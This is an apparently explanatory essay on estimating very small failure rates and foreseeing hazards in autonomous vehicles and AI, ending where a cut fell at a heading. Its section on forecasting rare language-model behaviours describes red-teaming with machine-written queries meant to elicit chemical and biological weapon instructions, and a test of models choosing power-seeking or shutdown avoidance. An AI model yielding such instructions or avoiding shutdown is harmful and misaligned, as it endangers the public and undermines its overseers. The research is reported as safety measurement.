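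Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Computers had become fast enough to run very long tests on emulators, but this shifted the doubt to whether the emulator and the method of checking each answer could be trusted. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor about 20 years earlier.

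Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a fixed limit beyond which nobody can validate software, although readers often attribute a figure such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands to their 1993 paper. They argue that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. They also complain that nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Such data would help in deciding how much confidence a mathematical proof should add to the confidence gained from testing.

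### Starting from a partial belief

A Bayesian calculation combines test results with what people believed about the failure rate beforehand. It normally needs those beliefs as a complete probability distribution over failure rates, which nobody has. Anyone who writes one down is likely to add assumptions they can't justify, and when the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions largely determine the result.

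Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement that the maker can defend. It then finds the distribution least favourable to the maker among those consistent with that statement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this method to the RAND problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

Suppose that before any road tests, a maker is 90% confident that its car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% of the probability all falls on a car just slightly worse than human drivers, because that is the unacceptable car hardest to tell from a good one. The odds of a good car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of e^((p−ε)n), where p is the human death rate and ε is the maker's target rate. They need to grow by a factor of 19/9,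 or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

If the maker is only 10% confident at the start, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 19:1. That is a factor of 171 and takes 476 million miles. So the method can require more or less driving than RAND's, depending entirely on the initial belief.

The method also requires much more driving if a maker's cars have killed people. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after 43 deaths, a maker with the 90% belief would need 79 billion miles to show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion in the RAND analysis. With this belief alone, no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is better than the maker's original target.

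The 90% figure still needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. Rushby describes a way to use evidence of this kind. An assessor can validly multiply the failure rate of a complex program by the probability that a simple program monitoring it has any fault at all, though not by the monitor's own failure rate. If the complex program fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the pair fails on at most about 1 demand in 10 million.

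This seems the most promising route to small failure probabilities, but the 1 in 1,000 is a degree of belief. Rushby notes that the main source of failure in safety-critical systems seems to be software built to the wrong requirements. A monitor proved correct against a wrong requirement is not perfect in his sense, so the assessor also has to allow for the chance that the requirement is wrong.

### Stable conditions, representative tests and unchanged software

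All the calculations so far treat the test as a sample of future use. Suppose a fleet drives its 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of them in snow. Those 2.75 million miles show only that the death rate in snow is below about 1.09 per million miles, which is a hundred times the average human rate. If the fleet then moves to a city where it snows all winter, its overall record is weak evidence of how safe it will be there.

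*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operational design domain lists the conditions a car may meet, but not how often it will meet them. Ordinary road testing samples conditions at roughly their natural frequency if the test cars drive where and when customers will. Scenario-based testing deliberately picks difficult situations, so it may find faults sooner, but the share of scenarios a car fails is not its risk on the road. To estimate that risk, testers must multiply the chance of failure in each scenario by how often the scenario occurs, then add up the results. *CUBICS* (2026) takes a similar approach, estimating failure probabilities separately for each situation.

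The frequencies of rare scenarios are poorly known. Testers also have to rely partly on judgement to decide whether a test scenario is similar enough to the real one for its result to count.

Software changes cause a different problem, because the test record belongs to the old version. Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper quantifies the effect. Suppose the maker with the 90% belief and 69 million clean miles, just enough to support the claim that its car is as safe as a human driver, releases an update. If it is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more clean miles. If it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million more, which is more than twice as many as the first version needed.

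The 90% belief behind this last result was about the first version. If the maker has equally good grounds for believing in the second version directly, it can do better by discarding the old record and starting afresh from those grounds. Otherwise, it knows only that the second version is probably no worse than the first. A company that updates its cars every month would have to drive 19 million miles a month to keep up, even at 99% confidence in every update.

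Even with fixed software and conditions, the log may omit which type of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to allow a car's planned manoeuvre. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. A coarse log might record four failures in 50,000 decisions without distinguishing between the two types. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

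A more detailed log takes work, and some of its entries are inferences. If the monitor brakes the car and no accident follows, analysts have to reconstruct in simulation what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad leave the uncertainty in that reconstruction out of their calculation.

### Failures of a type nobody has seen

A bound on the overall failure rate covers every type of failure, including types that nobody has thought of. But it doesn't show what share of future failures will be of new types, and that share matters to a maker who relies on finding and fixing problems one by one.

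Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a type not yet seen. Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 surprises, and 120 types occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is 120/1,000, or about 12%.

To see why, we can put the 1,000 log entries in random order. The last entry has a 12% chance of being one of the 120 whose type appears only once in the log, and therefore of being a new type of surprise when it arrived. If surprises keep coming independently from the same mix, the next one has nearly the same chance of being new.

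The estimate tells us a lot about types of surprise nobody has seen, but it doesn't show what they are or how much harm they do. It also depends on how finely people sort the log. If "mattress on the road" and "ladder on the road" are separate types, there will be more types with only one entry than if both count as "object on the road". A sensible rule is to treat two surprises as the same type if the same fix would deal with both. If the fleet moves to a new city, the mix of surprises changes and the 12% no longer applies.

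The estimate can also help a maker tell whether its risk is heavy-tailed, the case that worries Koopman and Widen. The two drone fleets from earlier each have ten crashes a year, but one fleet's crashes come from two causes and the other's from ten thousand. After ten years without any fixes, each fleet will have had about 100 crashes. With two causes, almost certainly no type of crash will appear only once in the log, so the estimated share of new types is zero. With ten thousand causes, about 99 of the 100 crashes will be the only one of their type, and the next crash will almost certainly be new too.

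A maker can run the same count on near misses and other surprises, and it should not wait for 100 crashes to find out which fleet it has.

The same pattern appears in ordinary software, where an IBM study found that many faults in large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini give the share of such faults as about a third, while Zhao and colleagues put it at over 60% in their 2025 paper. They warn that a clever test method may find many of these faults, but that fixing them may improve safety less than fixing a few that would each have caused an error every five years.

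A system with a heavy tail of rare failures can still be safe, since ten thousand causes can add up to a very small total risk. But to reduce that risk quickly, engineers need measures that work against many causes at once, such as a lower speed or a fallback that works without identifying the fault.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users then send it billions a day. Under the 3/n rule, 1,000 harmless answers would support only the claim that fewer than 3 in 1,000 answers are harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test by measuring how close each query came to producing a harmful answer.

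A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. A query's "elicitation probability" is the probability that it produces the harmful answer. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the forecast estimates how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

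The method assumes a pattern taken from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If the highest elicitation probability is 10^(−k), then multiplying the number of queries by ten divides k by a constant factor. With invented numbers and a factor of two, it looks like this:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
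| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who stopped at 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures, but the trend already suggests that they will appear with more queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

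To check the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, each meant to elicit instructions for making the substance. They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the measured value. They tested two versions of Claude and their base models, all made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked.

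The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates give developers false reassurance.

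Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, since calculating it takes little computation. A smaller experiment came closer to real use by sampling many answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking them for a keyword, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Another experiment forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under different standing instructions. Its errors were also small, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model's answers to those may not match what it does when it acts freely.

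Jones and colleagues had to measure the true values to check their forecasts, so they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They expect the trend to hold beyond that, which is plausible but untested. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

The method also requires developers to define the harmful behaviour beforehand. It can show that a foreseen failure is likely to appear at scale even though no test has produced it. Developers would need something closer to the Good-Turing count for behaviour nobody has thought to look for.

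### The Space Shuttle

People rarely get to compare a forecast of a very small risk with what happened. The Space Shuttle is an exception, because NASA flew it 135 times before retiring it. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 on the programme's 25th flight, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, which brought the programme's total to two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

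The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been. The outcome all but rules out the managers' figure, but it does not confirm the engineers' figure precisely, since 1 in 50 would fit just as well. NASA also redesigned parts of the shuttle after *Challenger*, so the 135 flights did not all test the same design.

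The shuttle's flight record before *Challenger* could not have settled the disagreement. By the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a loss show only that the loss rate is probably below about 1 in 8. The managers would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss to support their figure of 1 in 100,000.

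## Experiments on how well people foresee failures

A maker can use a failure rate to estimate how often a system will fail, but needs a list of what could go wrong to fix problems before release. Engineers have standard procedures for writing such lists. A few researchers have tested these procedures by giving two teams the same process to analyze, or by checking a team's list against incidents that happened.

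### Listing failures part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a machine part by part or a process step by step. Suppose a team applies it to the emergency brake of a small driverless shuttle bus. A radar measures the distance to anything ahead, a wheel sensor measures the speed, a computer determines when to brake, and a hydraulic unit presses the brake pads.

For each part, the team asks how it could fail, why, and with what effect. It then gives each failure a score from 1 to 10 for severity, another for probability and another for how hard the failure is to detect. The product of these scores is the failure's risk priority number. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

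| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Probability | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Dirt on the cover hides an obstacle | No braking | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| Wheel sensor | Reads too low | Braking starts too late | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Hydraulic unit | Leaks | Weak braking | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |
| Computer | Freezes | No braking | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

The team works on the highest number first, so it would probably begin by finding a way to keep the radar cover clean.

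Multiplying the scores is hard to defend. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. A failure with scores of 10, 1 and 6 has the same product, 60, as one with scores of 2, 5 and 6, although the first might kill someone and the second is a frequent nuisance. The method is still popular. In radiotherapy, for example, 48 of the 62 studies covered by a *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used it.

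### Listing unsafe commands

The shuttle can also hurt someone while all its parts work. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, looks for such cases by examining commands instead of parts. (Investigators also use the theory behind it to explain accidents afterwards.) *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes four steps, which for the shuttle go as follows:

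1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The loss is an injury, and one hazard is that the shuttle is moving towards a person who is too close for it to stop in time.
2. Draw the control structure. The computer sends "brake" and "release" commands to the hydraulic unit and receives distance and speed readings.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
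4. Work out how each of them could come about.

In step 3 the team checks each command for four kinds of error. For "brake", it might write:

- Missing: a person steps into the road and the computer does not brake.
- Given when it does harm: the computer brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag while passengers are standing.
- Badly timed: the computer brakes only when the gap is already shorter than the stopping distance.
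- Wrong duration: the computer stops braking while a person who has fallen is lying just in front of the bumper.

In step 4, the team asks why the computer would release the brake with a person in front of the vehicle. One answer is that the radar cannot detect anything below the bumper, and the software treats the lack of an echo as a clear road. Both work as specified, so a team that asks only how each part could fail may miss this cause. The team could still find it with FMEA if it counted the blind spot as a radar failure, but STPA leads to it more directly.

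*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) concludes that STPA can identify more types of hazard because it also covers those that arise without any component failure. This conclusion concerns the method's scope, and experiments are needed to test whether people using it find those hazards.

### Two lists of the same process

The most detailed tests come from hospitals. In 2009, two teams from the same English hospital trust, with 14 staff in all, separately applied FMEA to the prescribing, giving and monitoring of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team divided the process into five main steps and listed 50 failures. Only 17 failures were on both lists.

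Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with the trust's incident reports for the three years up to January 2009. They found 22 relevant reports, of which 13 described a type of failure that the teams had listed. Neither team had listed the failures in the other nine. Two of these concerned a drug prescribed by the wrong route, and seven concerned omitted doses, the most common incident in the reports. This test was easier than a real forecast because the incidents had already happened in the hospitals where the team members worked.

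The teams also expected most of their listed failures at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may have been closer to the truth. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which incident reports caught only about 6% of the adverse events found by reviewing patient records. Such underreporting also makes 13 out of 22 a rough measure, since staff may report some kinds of failure much more readily than others.

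In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested two methods on a London service for patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five each included three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours. The other spent two hours on a structured what-if technique, in which a facilitator goes through the process asking questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" Both groups had the same facilitators and process diagram.

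The what-if group found 61 risks and the FMEA group found 72. The FMEA group also found 17 of the what-if group's 61 risks and partly covered 11 more. It gave 12 of its own risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The what-if group fully identified none of these 12 and missed seven entirely, including recording the wrong dose. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

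### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can also show roughly how much is missing from both. The method comes from counting wild animals. If a second catch contains 37% of the animals that a biologist marked in the first, it probably contains about 37% of the whole population.

If partial matches count as half, the FMEA group found 37% of the what-if group's risks, so the 72 risks the FMEA group listed should be about 37% of the total. Using a version of this calculation for small samples, Potts and colleagues estimate a total of about 190 risks. The two lists together contain about 110 of them, which leaves about 80 that neither group found. The same reasoning gives an estimate of about 147 failures for the antibiotic teams, which listed 83 of them.

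These totals are probably too low. The calculation assumes that the groups worked independently and were as likely to think of one risk as another. If some risks are obvious to everybody and others to almost nobody, the lists overlap more than expected, as the failures of separately written programs do, and the estimate comes out too low.

If each new team independently found a third of the risks, five teams would together find 87% of them. That would be expensive but worthwhile for a brake. Adding teams would not help with risks that they all leave out for the same reason, and Potts and colleagues found some of those. Earlier investigations and interviews had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but it was almost absent from both lists because the shared diagram covered only what the service itself controlled. The FMEA group discussed whether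 patients understood their treatment but set the subject aside because it did not fit the procedure. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the service takes blood samples.

This is probably the most useful result for makers of autonomous vehicles. An engineer whose diagram covers only the vehicle will leave out the phone network, and so will a more careful team working from the same diagram. The robotaxis that stopped in the street when a concert overloaded the network had a problem of this kind.

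### Comparing the methods in a classroom

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. They divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system, using a different technique for each. The groups had two hours of training before each task and two hours to do it.

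The researchers counted the software safety requirements that each group wrote, such as a rule that train doors must stay shut while the train is moving. They divided this count by the total for all three methods and called the result recall.

| Method | Mean recall | Median share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
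| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The differences in recall were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA was the most thorough but took the most time. But by their figures, the STPA groups wrote slightly more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups.

"Recall" normally means the share of all the real items that someone finds. Here the three figures add up to 100%, so each is the method's share of everything the students wrote, and a longer list always scores higher. The shares of requirement types are better evidence, because repeating one type does not raise them. But each method produced only three group reports, one for each system, and nobody checked the reports against real failures.

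Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an earlier study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the standard aviation safety process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA found hazards that the standard process omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. This agrees with the classroom result, but it is a single case study led by STPA's inventor.

None of these experiments shows how good an industrial hazard list is. An experienced brake team has months, specialists, test results and the lists from earlier models, and it may catch on the test track what it missed on paper. A company also has deadlines and a financial interest in a short list, and no classroom exercise or one-day workshop reproduced these pressures. Counting risks also gives them all equal weight, so a team that finds the fatal risk but misses twenty trivial ones scores lower than a team that finds the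 twenty and misses the fatal one. To settle how far these results apply to industry, researchers would have to compare the lists that manufacturers wrote before release with what later went wrong.

### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can write a hazard list in seconds, so if its lists were good enough, several runs could replace several teams. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2023 case study of STPA, researchers asked ChatGPT for the unsafe control actions of an emergency brake. Some of its answers were sensible, such as braking too late or with the wrong force. Others, such as "over-reliance on braking" and wear on the brakes, did not qualify because they were not commands in a context that leads to a hazard.

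Models have improved a great deal since then. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent ones, including GPT-5.5, on 3,000 cases from the car industry, with 1,000 of them kept for the final test. Every case involves the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for, but the road, weather, speeds and other traffic vary. Certified engineers had analysed each case under ISO 26262, rating how often the situation occurs, how badly it could hurt someone, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. A fixed table in the standard turns these ratings into a safety level, from D for the strictest requirements to A for the mildest, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough.

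The models nearly always named the right people at risk. They did poorly on the safety level, where the best score was 0.261 out of a possible 1. The score weights all the levels equally, so a model cannot do well by always giving the most common answer. A few simple rules based on speed, distance and type of road user scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. This raised the share of cases at levels A to C that the models wrongly rated as QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. In practice, such an error could remove the special safety requirements for a hazard that engineers had already found.

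The paper describes the models as generally good at writing up hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with their scores of around 0.2 out of 1 for the chain from cause to harm. The models often left out important details, such as a bend or a slippery surface. In one example, the model omitted a downhill road that the engineers had mentioned. The scenario as printed does not mention a slope either, so some of the low scores may reflect information that the model never received.

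SAFARI gives the model the malfunction at the start, so it tests how well a model assesses a known hazard, not whether it can think of a new one. Its engineers' 90% agreement also cannot be compared with the two antibiotic teams' overlap of 17 failures out of 50, because the engineers reviewed existing entries while the teams started from scratch.

Searching for new failures may suit language models better, because a simulator can check their suggestions. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, a language model proposes layouts for the simulator, and a second model criticises them before the simulator runs them. Depending on the results, the program then varies the most revealing layouts or tries quite different ones. The paper reports that this found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods. A poor suggestion here wastes only some computing time, whereas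 a wrong safety level can go straight into the design. But the search finds only failures that the simulator can reproduce and that someone has set it to measure.

### Judging a failure after it has happened

After an accident, people ask whether the hazard list should have included a hazard it left out. By then they know the outcome, which changes their answer even when they try to ignore it.

*Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, showed that people judge an outcome to have been more likely when they are told it happened. Participants all read the same description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know how the war had ended gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Groups told that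 one of the other outcomes had happened gave that outcome a higher probability instead.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still overestimated how much they would have known. Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found the same bias.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested how hindsight affects judgments about a safety precaution. One group of participants read evidence as if at a hearing before any flood, and 24% wanted the city to pay for a precaution against flooding. Another group read matching evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not having taken the precaution. A third group also judged the case after the flood, but with instructions meant to counteract hindsight. Its answers did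 not differ significantly from the second group's.

Some of this shift can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a flood is either 1% or 20% and considers both equally likely. The average is 10.5%. A flood in the first year makes the higher figure twenty times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to 19%. The city should use the new figure when it plans for next year. But it had only the 10.5% when it made its decision, and people who judge that decision by the 19% are blaming it for information it did not have. (What courts do about this is a matter for negligence law.)

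Hindsight therefore makes unforeseeable failures look foreseeable. An investigator can reduce this bias by giving the original design documents to engineers who do not know what happened and asking them to list the hazards. If several of them independently list the hazard that caused the accident, that is much better evidence that it was foreseeable than the opinions of any number of experts who have read the accident report.

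### Predicting what an AI system will do

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that people's ability to predict one another does not carry over to AI. People can anticipate each other because they share a biology, basic experiences and often a culture. An AI system shares none of these and may rely on cues that no person would use. Yet its fluent language leads people to credit it with human motives and common sense. Rane concludes that users cannot be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour. The makers of these systems could foresee more of it through testing, but she argues that they currently have little incentive to do so.

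Rane's evidence comes from other people's studies and from striking cases. In one, Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine and stocked it with tungsten cubes, which Rane says a human manager would not do. Such cases show that some AI failures are strange, but they cannot show how often people fail to predict an AI system's behaviour, because nobody wrote down a prediction beforehand and Rane chose the cases knowing how they ended.

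Some of her cases also fit the argument badly. She cites the Uber test car that hit a pedestrian because, as she puts it, it did not understand jaywalking. The car may have failed for a reason alien to people, but anyone who has driven in a city could have listed pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk as a hazard.

Another of her examples is an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but was really recognising the snow in the background of its wolf pictures. The example appears to come from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), for which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built such a classifier on purpose. They showed its answers for ten pictures, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them which parts of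 each picture had determined the answer, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

This supports both parts of Rane's argument on a small scale. More than half of the students missed the flaw at first, despite their training, and nearly all saw it with the right tool. But the flaw was simple and the researchers had planted it, so finding an unknown one in a large system is probably much harder.

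Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan measured such expectations on a larger scale in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people a question and whether it was answered correctly, then asked how this changed their expectations for a different question. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 subjects and tasks. People generalised consistently enough that a program could learn to predict how their expectations would change.

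The language models did not always match those expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. A weaker model makes enough visible mistakes to put people off, but when a stronger one answers some questions correctly, people trust it with others that it gets wrong. A system that performs better on average can therefore do more harm through its mistakes if people expand their use of it faster than its abilities grow. A passenger watching a car drive sees different evidence from the written questions that Vafa and colleagues studied, but may likewise infer from a long run of smooth trips that the car can handle other situations.

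## Experiments on noticing and handling the unexpected during operation

A self-driving car will sooner or later meet a situation that isn't on its maker's list of hazards. It may still be safe if it can detect that something is unusual and then slow down, stop or hand over to a person in time. The maker then has to know what ordinary inputs look like and how long these responses take, but doesn't have to foresee the situation itself.

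### Inside the envelope but outside the training data

A learned component's operational design domain rarely matches the range of inputs it has learned to handle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, but the reader may also have failed to learn a European sign inside it, because the sign is rare and appears in only a few training images or because of how engineers set up the training.

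In the last two cases the car is on a European road, as its documents require, and nothing about the road reveals the problem. The cause can also be inside the machine, for example when a software module that expects Celsius receives a temperature in Fahrenheit.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a monitor for self-parking cars. Engineers start from a hazard, such as failing to see a pedestrian, and trace its causes back to conditions that are easy to measure, like rain, fog, light and speed. While the car drives, the monitor combines current readings of these conditions into a confidence score for the car's object detector.

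This works only for conditions that somebody has linked to a hazard. Measuring fog, for example, doesn't help a car handle an unfamiliar sign. The method can also refine the limits automatically from simulated drives, but someone has to check the result. In Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's example, a car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather can satisfy both a rule that puts it inside the envelope and a rule that puts it outside.

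### Scores and thresholds

Engineers use an out-of-distribution detector for conditions that no instrument measures directly. It scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest score is the highest probability a classifier outputs. A sign classifier gives each sign it was trained to recognize a probability, and these add up to 1. If "stop" gets 0.97, the image probably resembles the training images, but if the highest probability is only 0.40, it may not. This score fails when the classifier gives a high probability to the wrong sign, which can happen because ordinary training includes no examples of signs outside the known classes. Other detectors measure how far an image is from the training images in the network's internal representation, or compare it with written descriptions of things outside the known classes.

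Raising the alarm threshold catches more novel signs but also wrongly flags more ordinary ones. In a made-up example, an alarm that goes off when the score is below 0.5 might catch 60% of novel signs and wrongly flag 1% of ordinary ones, while a threshold of 0.9 might catch 95% and wrongly flag 20%. Reducing both errors requires a score that better separates novel signs from ordinary ones.

### One correct alarm in 530

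Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel situations and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and that one situation in 10,000 is novel. In a million situations:

- 100 are novel, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 49,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, about one in 530. If the car assesses one situation per second, it encounters a novel one about every 2 hours and 47 minutes and raises 180 false alarms an hour.

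One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. If each situation yields three images and the errors are independent, the detector flags all three in 86% of novel situations and 0.0125% of ordinary ones, so about two alarms in five are correct. But the errors aren't independent, because a puddle whose reflection causes a false alarm in one image will probably cause one in the next two.

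A system can tolerate more false alarms if its response to them is mild. A car can ease off the accelerator many times a day without harm, but it can't make an emergency stop every 20 seconds. So a sensible design responds mildly to weak alarms, though this helps only if a mild response is enough when the danger is real.

### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which can bound a learned model's errors, can also set an alarm threshold. A maker records the scores of 9,999 ordinary situations and puts the threshold at the highest. The next ordinary situation is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score of all 10,000, so it raises a false alarm with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. More generally, with n recorded scores and the threshold at the k-th smallest, the probability is at most

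(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

If the detector in the example still caught 95% of novel situations at the 1-in-10,000 threshold, about half its alarms would be correct. But a higher threshold makes the detector miss more of them, and the formula gives no limit on misses. To calculate one, the maker would need a sample of the novel situations the car will meet.

The formula assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Images from one afternoon break this assumption, because each is nearly a copy of the one before and none shows a winter morning. The limit also applies only to the average false alarm rate. If a tenth of all driving is at night, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate could raise false alarms in 1% of ordinary situations by day and 41% by night.

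### Inputs close to and far from the training data

Researchers test detectors by training a classifier on some categories of photographs and then mixing in photographs from other categories. "Far" photographs differ obviously from the training images, and "near" ones closely resemble them.

The usual measure, FPR95, fixes one of the two error rates at 5% and reports the other, although papers differ on which they fix. A detector that guesses at random scores 95%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen novel picture is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%.

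*TINS* (2026) and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) report results for their methods on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories. *AOE* (2026) gives figures for a simple score, the highest probability the model assigns to any category, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in ten and a hundred categories.

| Source | Training images | Novel images | FPR95 | AUROC |
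|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TINS* | ImageNet-1K | Near (SSB-hard) | 61.68% | 81.38% |
| *TINS* | ImageNet-1K | Far (iNaturalist) | 0.21% | 99.93% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet-1K | Near (NINCO) | 60.90% | 84.16% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet-1K | Far (Textures) | 18.17% | 96.74% |
| *AOE*, simple score | CIFAR-10 | Near, average | 48.17% | 88.03% |
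| *AOE*, simple score | CIFAR-10 | Far, average | 31.72% | 90.73% |
| *AOE*, simple score | CIFAR-100 | Near, average | 54.80% | 80.27% |
| *AOE*, simple score | CIFAR-100 | Far, average | 58.70% | 77.76% |

The new methods are almost perfect on some far pictures but poor on near ones. An FPR95 of 61.68% means that the detector either misses 62% of novel pictures while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary ones, or catches 95% of novel pictures while wrongly flagging 62% of ordinary ones. If one situation in 10,000 is novel, about one alarm in 1,300 would be correct in the first case and one in 6,500 in the second. The detector in the earlier example, with both error rates at 5%, is therefore better than these methods are on near pictures.

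Progress on the smaller sets has been faster. On CIFAR-100, *TINS* cut the near FPR95 from 62.54%, for an earlier method, to 33.44%.

A maker can't choose a detector by overall score alone, because the best choice depends on what kind of novelty to expect. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that one method, G-ODIN, did best on far pictures for CIFAR-100 but worst on near pictures for every training set. Papers also differ on what counts as near or far. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats iNaturalist as near, while *TINS* treats it as far. Photographs from these collections only loosely resemble the view from a moving car, so the percentages do not apply to driving, although near inputs are probably difficult there too.

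### Whether a detector can be learned at all

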